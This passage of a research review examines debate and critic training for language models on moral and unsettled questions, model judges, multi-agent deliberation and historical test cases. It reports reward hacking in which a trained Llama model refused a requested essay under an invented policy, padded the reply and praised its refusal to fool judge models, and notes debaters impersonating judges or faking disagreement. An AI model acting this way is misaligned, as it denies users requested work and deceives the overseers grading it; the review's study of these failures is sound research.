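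| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 77,000 |

In programming, where the critic proposed test cases, the gains were smaller. One model's average score on standard benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that used eleven times as many training problems and ran about forty times as many test cases.

When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in the programming experiment, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% as the writer learned to avoid them. With a frozen critic in the biography experiment, a smaller model reached about the same share of correct facts as before, but partly by writing fewer facts. These results support Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

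The validator mattered even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training. The method therefore extends to moral arguments only where someone can check the objection. A validator can look up a survey that Bob says Alice misquoted, but it can only offer an opinion on whether her argument treats the patient as a child. Biased verdicts could also harm training more than random ones, because the model can learn to produce arguments that the bias favors.

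The scoring rule is another obstacle. RLAC counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement. This suits a biography, but nearly every moral argument faces some objection that a reasonable judge would accept. A good enough critic would always find one, so Alice would earn 0 whatever she wrote.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) replaces the validator with a judge. The judge rewards a critic if its critique identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the text improves as intended. This removes the need for checkable requirements, but the reward again depends on the judge's opinion of what counts as a weakness.

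### What models learn from a model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied how well such opinions work in training. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the answer key. It scored replies to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues then trained models to get high scores from the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' replies.

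| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Marks from gpt-oss-120b during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| The same, with a list of criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement, so the three judges looked almost equally good before training. Their agreement on ordinary replies did not predict how reliable they would be when a model was being trained to get favorable judgments from them.

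When Liu and colleagues read the replies, the judge that reasoned no longer seemed to have solved the problem. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a small Llama model trained by a similar judge refused, citing a policy against such essays that it had made up. It then inserted text to make the reply look finished and added a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so replies they inspected. It still fooled gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote that model's instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges a public test called Arena-Hard, where the Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5.

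A developer choosing a judge for debate therefore can't rely on its agreement with people or a stronger model, or on its careful reasoning about ordinary arguments. But the trained model in this experiment had no opponent to answer it. In a debate, Bob would have every reason to tell the judge that no such policy exists, and in Kenton and colleagues' runs Alice stopped impersonating the judge once she had a real opponent.

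Bob could also use the trick himself. In a version of the experiment where the judge compared two replies, the Llama model learned to restate the user's request with added requirements that its own reply met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. A debater could similarly restate the question about the dying patient as one about a patient who has asked not to know. Seeing a rival answer doesn't by itself protect the judge. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, the model hacked it faster than when the judge saw only one. No one has tested whether a rival who can reply would protect the judge better against Liu's tricks.

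### Moral arguments without an opponent

No published study appears to have trained opposing debaters on a judge's verdicts about ethical, philosophical or policy questions. Some studies come close. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a model to argue over three turns about two-sided claims, but its main reward is for persuasion. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents a program that consistently won simulated policy debates before an AI judge. It builds its speeches by repeatedly searching a large archive of debate evidence and correcting its drafts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the learner acts but does not argue. Each judge covers one moral value, such as environmental sustainability, and calculates a reward from arguments for and against the learner's actions.

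The closest experiment to training by debate without an answer key is by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet at Google DeepMind, in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight arguments at a time, and the same model judged every pair for quality, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward. Unlike in a debate, no argument replied to another.

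The model learned to write in a more commanding style, using "must" and "should" far more often and "because" and "even if" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave it other kinds of moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% |
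| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. The fall on fables is small, though larger than chance would easily explain. Choosing the moral of a fable is also a narrow test. In a debate, an opponent might have attacked an argument that said "must" without giving a reason, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would fail in the same way. It does show that a model can learn a style from a judge whose preferences look sound. Before training, this judge agreed with people about which of two arguments was better in 93% of cases where people had a strong preference and the judge's verdict didn't depend on the order in which it saw the arguments.

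### Substitutes for an answer key

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ethical deliberation among the tasks on which every reward is a proxy, so a model can earn the reward without reasoning better. A developer can test for this without an answer key, but a model can pass each of these tests while reasoning badly.

A stronger judge that takes no part in training can catch some failures. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b exposed the models that had hacked the simpler judges. If such a judge's scores fall, that is a good reason to stop training, but rising scores are much less informative because the invented policies also earned them. In ethics, both judges may have learned from similar text to score the phrase "treats the patient as a child" highly, and Alice could use it to raise her score with both.

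Expert panels would spot an invented policy at once, but they have their own tastes. A model could learn that philosophers like a familiar distinction and a reply to the obvious objection, and use both to support whatever conclusion most of the panel already holds. Experts also agree only moderately about the quality of arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared three experts' ratings using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of experts scored 0.43 to 0.55, and a larger version of Gemma scored 0.45 to 0.47 with each expert. By this measure, the model agrees with the experts about as much as they agree with each other, but that doesn't show whether the arguments it ranks highest reach the right conclusions.

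Rewording a question and checking whether the model's answer changes shows whether the answer depends on the wording. But a model that condemns every lie, including one told to hide a refugee from a murderer, would pass this test. Consistency is also easy to produce. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four chosen examples in the untrained model's instructions, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. A developer who tested only the order would have seen a large improvement and missed the problem with framing.

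Having debaters swap sides separates their skill from the appeal of the answers they defend, but training can still exploit whatever makes an answer appealing. If the phrase "treats the patient as a child" wins votes and only the side arguing "no" can use it, "no" will win whichever model defends it, and Alice will learn to answer "no" because of that phrase. Similarly, the DeepMind model learned to say "must" even though its judge read every pair in both orders.

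Using several of these tests would catch more problems than relying on one, particularly if the training never rewarded the model for passing them. The DeepMind model's tendency to side with the storyteller showed up without an answer key, but detecting the fall in performance on fables required one. For harder questions, a developer could build a key from old controversies that evidence has since settled.

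## What happens when language models deliberate on moral dilemmas

Developers can also study how models change one another's minds on questions without ground truth. In deliberation, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. No judge picks a winner, and most studies involve no training. The results still matter for debate training, where the judge is usually also a model and is supposed to vote for the better argument. If models change their moral verdicts because others outnumber them or spoke first, a debater could learn to exploit those tendencies to win votes.

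### Groups that accept more harm

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with groups of two or three copies of the same model. Six models were given standard moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. A model on its own rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7. In a group, the copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, then each gave a final rating in private.

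Groups were more accepting than single models of harming someone directly, as in the pushing case. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times those of single models. Ratings of indirect harm, such as by flipping a switch, did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. The odds were about five times as high for Gemma 3 and less than twice as high for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three.

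Human groups also shift this way, and in 2025 Marta Rokosz and colleagues traced the human shift to a greater sensitivity to consequences. The shift in the models had no common explanation. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when that gave the best outcome, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to some acts with the worst outcomes. "Utilitarian" may not be the right word for the shift, because on a standard questionnaire, groups in five of the six models became more accepting of direct harm for a good end, but no single model became significantly more impartial between strangers and friends. Keshmirian and colleagues do report a rise in impartiality when they pool the models.

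A utilitarian might welcome some of these shifts that a believer in strict rights would not. The experiment also does not show how much of the change the other copies caused. The single models did not go through six rounds, so writing about the dilemma at length may have caused part of it.

### Who gives way to whom

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that divided commenters most. Two models from different companies each picked one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was at fault or that nobody was. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change sides merely to agree.

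The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas on which each model abandoned its first verdict when both models answered at the same time.

| Pair | First model revised | Second model revised | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

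GPT-4.1 and Gemini at first disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them and GPT-4.1 on six. They eventually agreed on 290, nearly always because Gemini had moved to GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 had initially cleared the author in 85% of dilemmas and Gemini in only 51%, so agreement usually meant a more lenient verdict.

The effect of speaking order suggests that better arguments alone don't explain why GPT-4.1 almost never gave up a verdict it had already stated. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, the pair agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously and about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 readily adopted a verdict that it read before answering.

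Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these two tendencies with a statistical model. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. Each earlier speaker in the same round who chose a verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but had almost no effect on Claude's. The order of the speakers therefore affected the verdicts, much as the order of the cases did with philosophers.

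The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled the values that each explanation appealed to, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When a pair initially disagreed but later agreed, the overlap in the values they cited grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% for pairs that never agreed. But models tend to write explanations that support their verdicts, however they reached them, so the growing overlap doesn't show that these values led the models to agree.

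Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more often than any other model, yet it also failed to reach agreement most often. Frequent revision is therefore not a sign of open-mindedness. Like GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely revised its verdicts, but it did not follow earlier speakers.

### Reasons, second thoughts and conformity

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale and varied the social situation one part at a time. In one experiment, they showed each model a position it had not chosen and changed only whose view they said it was. GPT-4o came to prefer the position 91% of the time when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. The gap between its own answer and another AI's was thus 74 points for GPT-4o, but it was much smaller in newer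 models, at 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen 3.7 Max.

In another experiment, four copies of a model deliberated, and the researchers assigned positions to three of them. Among the five more capable models, the fourth copy generally kept its view as long as one other copy shared it. When all three others disagreed, it gave its original answer less than a 50% chance by the end in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weakest models. Three of the five more capable models were more confident when one copy agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed.

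Models also moved readily towards views close to their own and much less towards distant ones, even after Wang and Koch accounted for how persuasive each argument was. They call these patterns "inherited rather than rational", since closeness, ownership and headcount are not evidence. The claim about headcount is slightly too strong, because three people who reach the same view independently do provide some evidence, though three copies of one model arguing for positions an experimenter assigned do not.

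A model that never yields can't learn from a good argument, so holding firm isn't the same as reasoning well. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which restages the jury deliberation from a film, reports that flexibility was more closely associated with human-like persuasion than general capability was.

A model may also revise its answer without seeing any other model's. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using multiple-choice exam questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question. When they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after a request to reconsider, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

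Just asking the copies to reconsider changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the copy saw only what the others had chosen. Seeing the others' reasons changed a further 487 of the 5,200 answers to one that another copy had given. Of these, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions after the copies exchanged reasons, the same as after they reconsidered alone.

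Only the last two results need an answer key, so researchers could run the same three conditions on moral dilemmas and learn how many revisions depend on reasons. The Reddit study lacked that control, and the models might have made some of their revisions if simply asked again. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model for a verdict outside any debate, Gemini's answer matched its first verdict in the debates only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. Gemini may have conceded so often partly because its verdicts were unstable to begin with.

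### Debate or vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why exchanging views often adds little. In its model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its count. The agent then adds one to the matching count for each answer it hears, including its own.

Suppose five copies of a model consider a question whose right answer is yes. Each starts with a count of 3 for yes and 2 for no, so it believes yes with 60% confidence. On average, three of the five say yes, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves confidence at 60%. In any one discussion, chance can push the belief up or down.

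| Copies that say yes | Probability | New belief in yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. Voting does help in this example, since a majority of the five first answers is right 68% of the time. Voting after a round of discussion lowers this to 67%, because the same five answers have influenced all the copies.

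Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on average, a vote among five copies scored 77%, and the best form of discussion scored 74%.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at the start. If each copy begins with 40% confidence in yes, the majority says yes only 32% of the time. Nobody knows whether the models' most likely answer about lying to a dying patient is right, so a vote could make the group either more or less accurate.

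The result about discussion doesn't require a right answer, since the arithmetic is the same if yes is wrong or if there is no fact of the matter. It does assume that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears. That suits copies of one model better than a pair like GPT-4.1 and Gemini, though Choi and colleagues also have a version for mixed groups. More importantly, they assume that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so it is not surprising that discussion doesn't shift their beliefs on average.

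The moral experiments fit this model poorly. It predicts that, on average, groups of identical copies will accept direct harm as much as single copies do, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that all six language models shifted the same way. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that some model families end a discussion outside the range of opinions they started with, which no rule based on averaging can reproduce. Discussion can evidently move models systematically on moral questions, but that is an improvement only if something pulls them towards the better answer. Choi and colleagues did this by freezing any agent that gave the correct answer, which raised the average on their benchmarks to about 83%, but they would not have known which agents to freeze on a moral question.

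### What agreement is worth

If a model says yes to a question 90% of the time, five copies answering independently will all say yes 59% of the time, whether or not yes is right. Their agreement shows what the model tends to say, which we could have learned by asking one copy several times.

Discussion doesn't seem to change a model's initial answer much. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, used 710 Reddit conflicts that had divided human raters. They gave each agent some of the facts and a side to start from, then let the group talk for three rounds. The final majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave on its own in 66–76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

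The groups also stopped mentioning many of the important facts. After three rounds, groups of GPT-4.1 no longer mentioned 54–65% of the facts that GPT-5 had marked as important for judging each case, while groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had dropped 22–23%. An agent may still take into account a fact it doesn't mention. But in a parallel test on news stories, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 68% of the important facts over three rounds when they talked to one another, and only 19% when they didn't. In less controversial conflicts, where a single model with all the facts had reached the correct verdict, the groups got 19% wrong.

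Groups that mixed models from three companies kept 60% of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for groups of different OpenAI models. Mixing companies is therefore preferable, but agreement within these groups still isn't independent evidence, because all large language models learn from much of the same text.

Conversations between copies of the same model may depend more on the model than on the topic. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied seven models on 20 controversial topics and found that these conversations drifted towards end points typical of the model, whatever the topic. This narrowness can be hard to see in a transcript. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of five agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies and scored almost the same as people on discourse quality (2.94 against 2.98), but only about a third as high on diversity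 of perspectives (6.5 against 18.8).

### Rewarding agreement, persuasion or new reasons

In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues trained a model partly on agreement. Two copies of Qwen3-14B with opposed outlooks, such as following protocol and improvising, discussed one of 1,100 artificial dilemmas for up to seven turns. If GPT-4o-mini decided that they had agreed on a concrete plan, it scored from 0 to 5 how well the outcome served an ideal combining knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Otherwise, the reward was 0.

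Agreement rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of turns the copies needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original's in 57–63% of comparisons. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and one of their examples shows how. A client tells his therapist that he committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model advises the therapist to guide him towards confessing voluntarily. That satisfies both confidentiality and justice only if the client agrees, and the dilemma is hard because he might refuse.

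A reward for agreement alone would be easier to exploit. Two copies could earn it by giving the model's usual answer, by having the second speaker copy the first, or by using wording vague enough for both to accept. This training would probably increase conformity, and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group shifts sharply to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold.

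Suppose that whenever Alice changes Bob's verdict, she earns a point and he loses one. Bob's safest policy is then never to change it. If the same model plays both Alice and Bob, it will learn to argue hard and concede nothing. Instructions alone have a similar but milder effect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to prioritize convincing their opponent, the models revised their verdicts less, and the share of dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and Claude never agreed rose from 9% to 18%. If Alice and Bob instead shared the point, they could learn to fake a disagreement and have Bob pretend to be persuaded. Debate training uses a separate judge, which gains nothing from holding firm or giving in.

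Alice could still learn to exploit the weaknesses that Wang and Koch measured. She might ask for several small concessions instead of one large one, or tell Bob that her position is the one he held earlier. If the judge is also a model, it may have the same weaknesses.

Rewarding new reasons would encourage models to keep considerations in the discussion, but someone has to decide what counts as a reason. In the case of the dying patient, Alice could point out that the doctor's contract doesn't mention lying and that the patient's cousin is a lawyer, which are new points but don't help resolve the dilemma. A developer could more safely reward a final answer for considering the facts in the original case, since checking that doesn't require knowing the right verdict. Choosing which facts matter still takes judgement, though human annotators agreed with GPT-5's choices about 77% of the time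 in the study by Wan and colleagues. The model would learn to mention that the patient had asked for the truth, but not how much weight to give his request.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* proposes measuring the discussion itself, including how much the agents respond to each other and whether one dominates. These measures match human judgements more closely than existing ones such as consensus. They could help a developer find discussions in which one model merely gave in. Using them as a reward would be riskier, because a model could learn to acknowledge every objection politely and then repeat its original answer.

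## Testing debate on controversies that were later settled

Debate can be tested on questions that went unsettled for decades and were later resolved. In 1925 geologists disagreed about whether the continents had moved, and by about 1970 nearly all agreed that they had. A developer could stage a debate on that question using only the evidence available in 1925, then check the verdict against what geologists know now.

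1. Choose a controversy and a date before new evidence or a proof settled it.
2. Give the debaters and the judge only material from before that date, and make sure that none of them knows the outcome.
3. Ask some judges how likely each side is to be right without a debate, and others after one, with the debaters swapping sides between debates.
4. Compare both sets of answers with the outcome, and with the opinions that experts published at the time.
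5. Repeat with many other controversies.

If judges side with the eventual winner more often after a debate, the debate has helped them weigh evidence that was still inconclusive. If they also do better than the experts of the time, debate has helped them draw more accurate conclusions from that evidence than specialists did. A developer would want the same result on a question that is open today.

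No published experiment appears to have tested debate on controversies that were later settled. Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 claims that experts had already checked. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* uses detective stories and leaves debates about scientific hypotheses to future work.

### Continental drift in 1925

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. *Quantum Abduction* (2025) uses the dispute that followed as an example of two hypotheses that stayed open for half a century. Suppose Alice defends drift in 1925 and Bob argues that the continents have always been where they are.

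| Evidence | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The same small freshwater reptile left fossils in Brazil and southern Africa | The two lands were joined | A land bridge connected them and later sank |
| Ancient glaciers scratched rocks in places that are now hot | Those places used to be nearer the South Pole | Climates change, and nobody fully understands why |
| Rock formations match across the South Atlantic | They formed as one | Similar conditions can produce similar rocks |
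| Surveys put Greenland farther west each time | It is moving | The surveys are inaccurate |
| Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation move continents | These forces could act over millions of years | They are far too weak |

A judge at the time would probably have found the last point decisive. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had calculated that the forces Wegener proposed could not push continents through solid rock, and he was right. Alice could reply that geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing what caused them. She could also argue that land bridges should not have sunk to the bottom of an ocean, because continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor. These are good replies, but they don't explain what could have moved the continents.

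A careful judge could therefore have voted for Bob. Suppose she starts 5% sure of drift, because it would overturn much of what geologists believe. She considers the fossils, glaciers and rocks eight times as likely if the continents moved, and the lack of a mechanism twice as likely if they did not. Her odds on drift start at 1:19, rise to 8:19, then fall to 4:19, a probability of 17%. A judge who starts at 20% and weighs everything the same way ends at 50%. Neither judge reasoned incorrectly, but the test would mark the first one wrong.

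This scoring would also give full marks to a judge who voted for continental drift because of the Greenland surveys that Wegener cited. Those surveys implied a speed of tens of metres a year, but the real figure is about two centimetres. Bob was right to dispute them, even though the continents do drift.

*The Coherence Principle* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a rule for choosing between physical theories. The rule could use only principles that experiments had confirmed before each dispute. In one of four historical cases, it seemed to favor the losing side, which held that the laws of physics are the same in a mirror. The paper acknowledges that hindsight may still have affected the test.

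The wording of the question matters too. Wegener was right that continents drift but wrong about why. Alice should win if the question is whether the continents have moved thousands of kilometres, but if it is whether Wegener's theory is correct, "it depends" is a better answer than either side's.

New instruments settled the matter in the 1960s by revealing how the sea floor spreads. A debate in 1925 could not have supplied those measurements, but it might have produced a better argument. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents beneath the crust, driven by radioactive heat, could carry the continents. If Alice had thought of this in 1925 and fully answered Bob's objection, the judge at 50% should have moved to 67%. A developer would want to know whether debate leads models to arguments like Holmes's, but a modern model can remember his from a textbook.

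### Keeping the outcome secret

If the judge already knows that the continents moved, her verdict is not evidence about the debate. If only the debaters know, the result can still mislead. Alice would choose the arguments that later research supported and leave out the argument about Greenland, even if every document she quoted dated from before 1925. The experiment would then test whether a debater who knows the truth can convey it, which the experiments with hidden passages already test.

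Instructions are an unreliable way to make a model ignorant. A prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells a model that its memory ends on a certain date and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however familiar it seems. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only by cause and effect. A model told to forget plate tectonics might avoid the term but still give too much weight to a line of earthquakes along the middle of the Atlantic. Carro and colleagues told the model judges with assigned beliefs to ignore their general knowledge, but a model playing an ignorant person may not weigh arguments as such a person would.

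Removing the answer from ordinary training data is no easier. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) points out that writing after a discovery, such as the Earth's orbit around the Sun, often mentions facts and technologies that depend on it. Training a new model only on text written before the discovery is more reliable.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have now trained language models on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text up to 1913 and compared it with other historical models. They asked each model about events from before and after its cutoff and had a modern model mark the answers. They also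 report results on a school science test, where guessing scores about 25% because most questions have four options.

| Model | Text ends | Earlier events it could describe | Later events it could describe | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | – | – | 51.6% |

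The science scores come from the models before anyone trained them to follow instructions. Even so, the historical models are much too weak for this test. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, easily outperforms talkie. Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on everyday situations, in 1800s style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. But Qwen remained well ahead. Two debaters that barely beat guessing on school science could not argue usefully about the strength of the Earth's crust.

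The low leakage figures are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that retains little of its training text will reveal little of any later material in it. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that a library had dated by its first issue. An early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger version has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Talkie's conversational training also relied on modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its replies, and after this training the early version answered in bulleted lists. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as the judges.

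Talkie would still be the natural choice for the debate over continental drift. Its training text ends more than thirty years before the evidence that settled the matter, and could include the 1924 English translation of Wegener's book. A developer would first have to check the model for knowledge of later geology and, as Bilder (2025) suggested for such experiments in *AI Like It's 1930*, keep ideas and terms from after the cutoff out of the prompts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Such a model might be good enough to judge a debate, but it would probably be a poor debater.

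For later disputes, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists models with other cutoffs, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers mostly use them to study forecasting, language or history. The experiment closest in subject is *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models trained on astronomy from before Copernicus still put the Earth at the center, but did not have them debate.

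Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* makes the more ambitious proposal of building a capable model trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Researchers could use it to find out which kinds of reasoning lead to good long-range predictions. Too little writing survives from before the 300-year cutoff to train such a model, so it would also need a great deal of artificial text. The modern models that generated this text could introduce knowledge from after the cutoff.

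### Disguising an old dispute

A developer who wants to use today's strongest models could disguise the dispute instead. The continents could become landmasses on an invented planet, with new names for the fossils and the scientists. But coastlines that fit together would reveal the real dispute, and leaving them out would weaken Alice's side. The developer could ask fresh copies of the model to guess the real dispute, and discard any disguised version they recognise. The resemblance might still influence a model that can't name the dispute.

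Changing the setting can also change how a model reasons. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) wrote sets of logical constraints that could not all be true, then rewrote them as reports from different laboratories. One answer satisfied more constraints, but another was closer to what a biologist would expect. Given the bare constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol found the answer that satisfied more of them in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 did so in 96%. Given the reports, Opus 5 often chose the expected answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no significant change. A judge that weighs evidence well in a debate about an invented planet could therefore still favor the accepted view when the debate is about the Earth.

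### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Some questions don't need to be disguised, because people settle them after a model's training has ended. A recent example is how few operations are needed to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n<sup>2.81</sup> operations, and mathematicians have since looked for the lowest possible exponent. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4.

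Suppose that in August 2026 Alice had argued that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, and Bob that it is higher. Alice could say that the best known exponent had fallen from 3 to about 2.371, and that nobody had proved it must stay above 2. She could add that intuitions about what is impossible had a poor record in this field. Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, and then found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

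Bob could quote the computer scientist François Le Gall, who told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and very hard to obtain. He could also cite known limits on the leading method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives 2.3725 as the limit for one version and about 2.3078 for broad generalisations. Alice would answer that the record was already below 2.3725, and that limits on one method do not apply to all methods.

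Both sides had honest arguments but no decisive one. The debate could have tested whether hearing Bob made a judge less sure of an answer that most experts favored. If her confidence in 2 fell from 80% to 65%, her squared error would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.42. A developer can still run this debate with a model whose training ended before September 2026 and that has no internet access.

The developer could then repeat the debate with the evidence from October. By then OpenAI had a method with an exponent of 9/4, and other mathematicians had re-proved the result. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had written the method out as an explicit algorithm. One group had also shown that this kind of argument could not go below 9/4. Alice could again reply that other kinds might. Comparing the two debates would show how the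 judge responds to new evidence that still doesn't settle the question.

However, a 111-page proof finally refuted Alice, and none of the arguments available to Bob in August came close to it. If a model could find such a proof during the debate, the test would become an ordinary mathematics problem.

### How many controversies a test would need

Since good reasoning from incomplete evidence is sometimes wrong, a judge who picks the eventual winner 65% of the time might be doing very well. One or two cases can't distinguish her from a judge who guesses. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of mistaking guessing for skill (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a judge who really is right 65% of the time. The number of controversies needed is about

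n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5))² ≈ 67,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The judge would have to be right about at least 41 of the 67.

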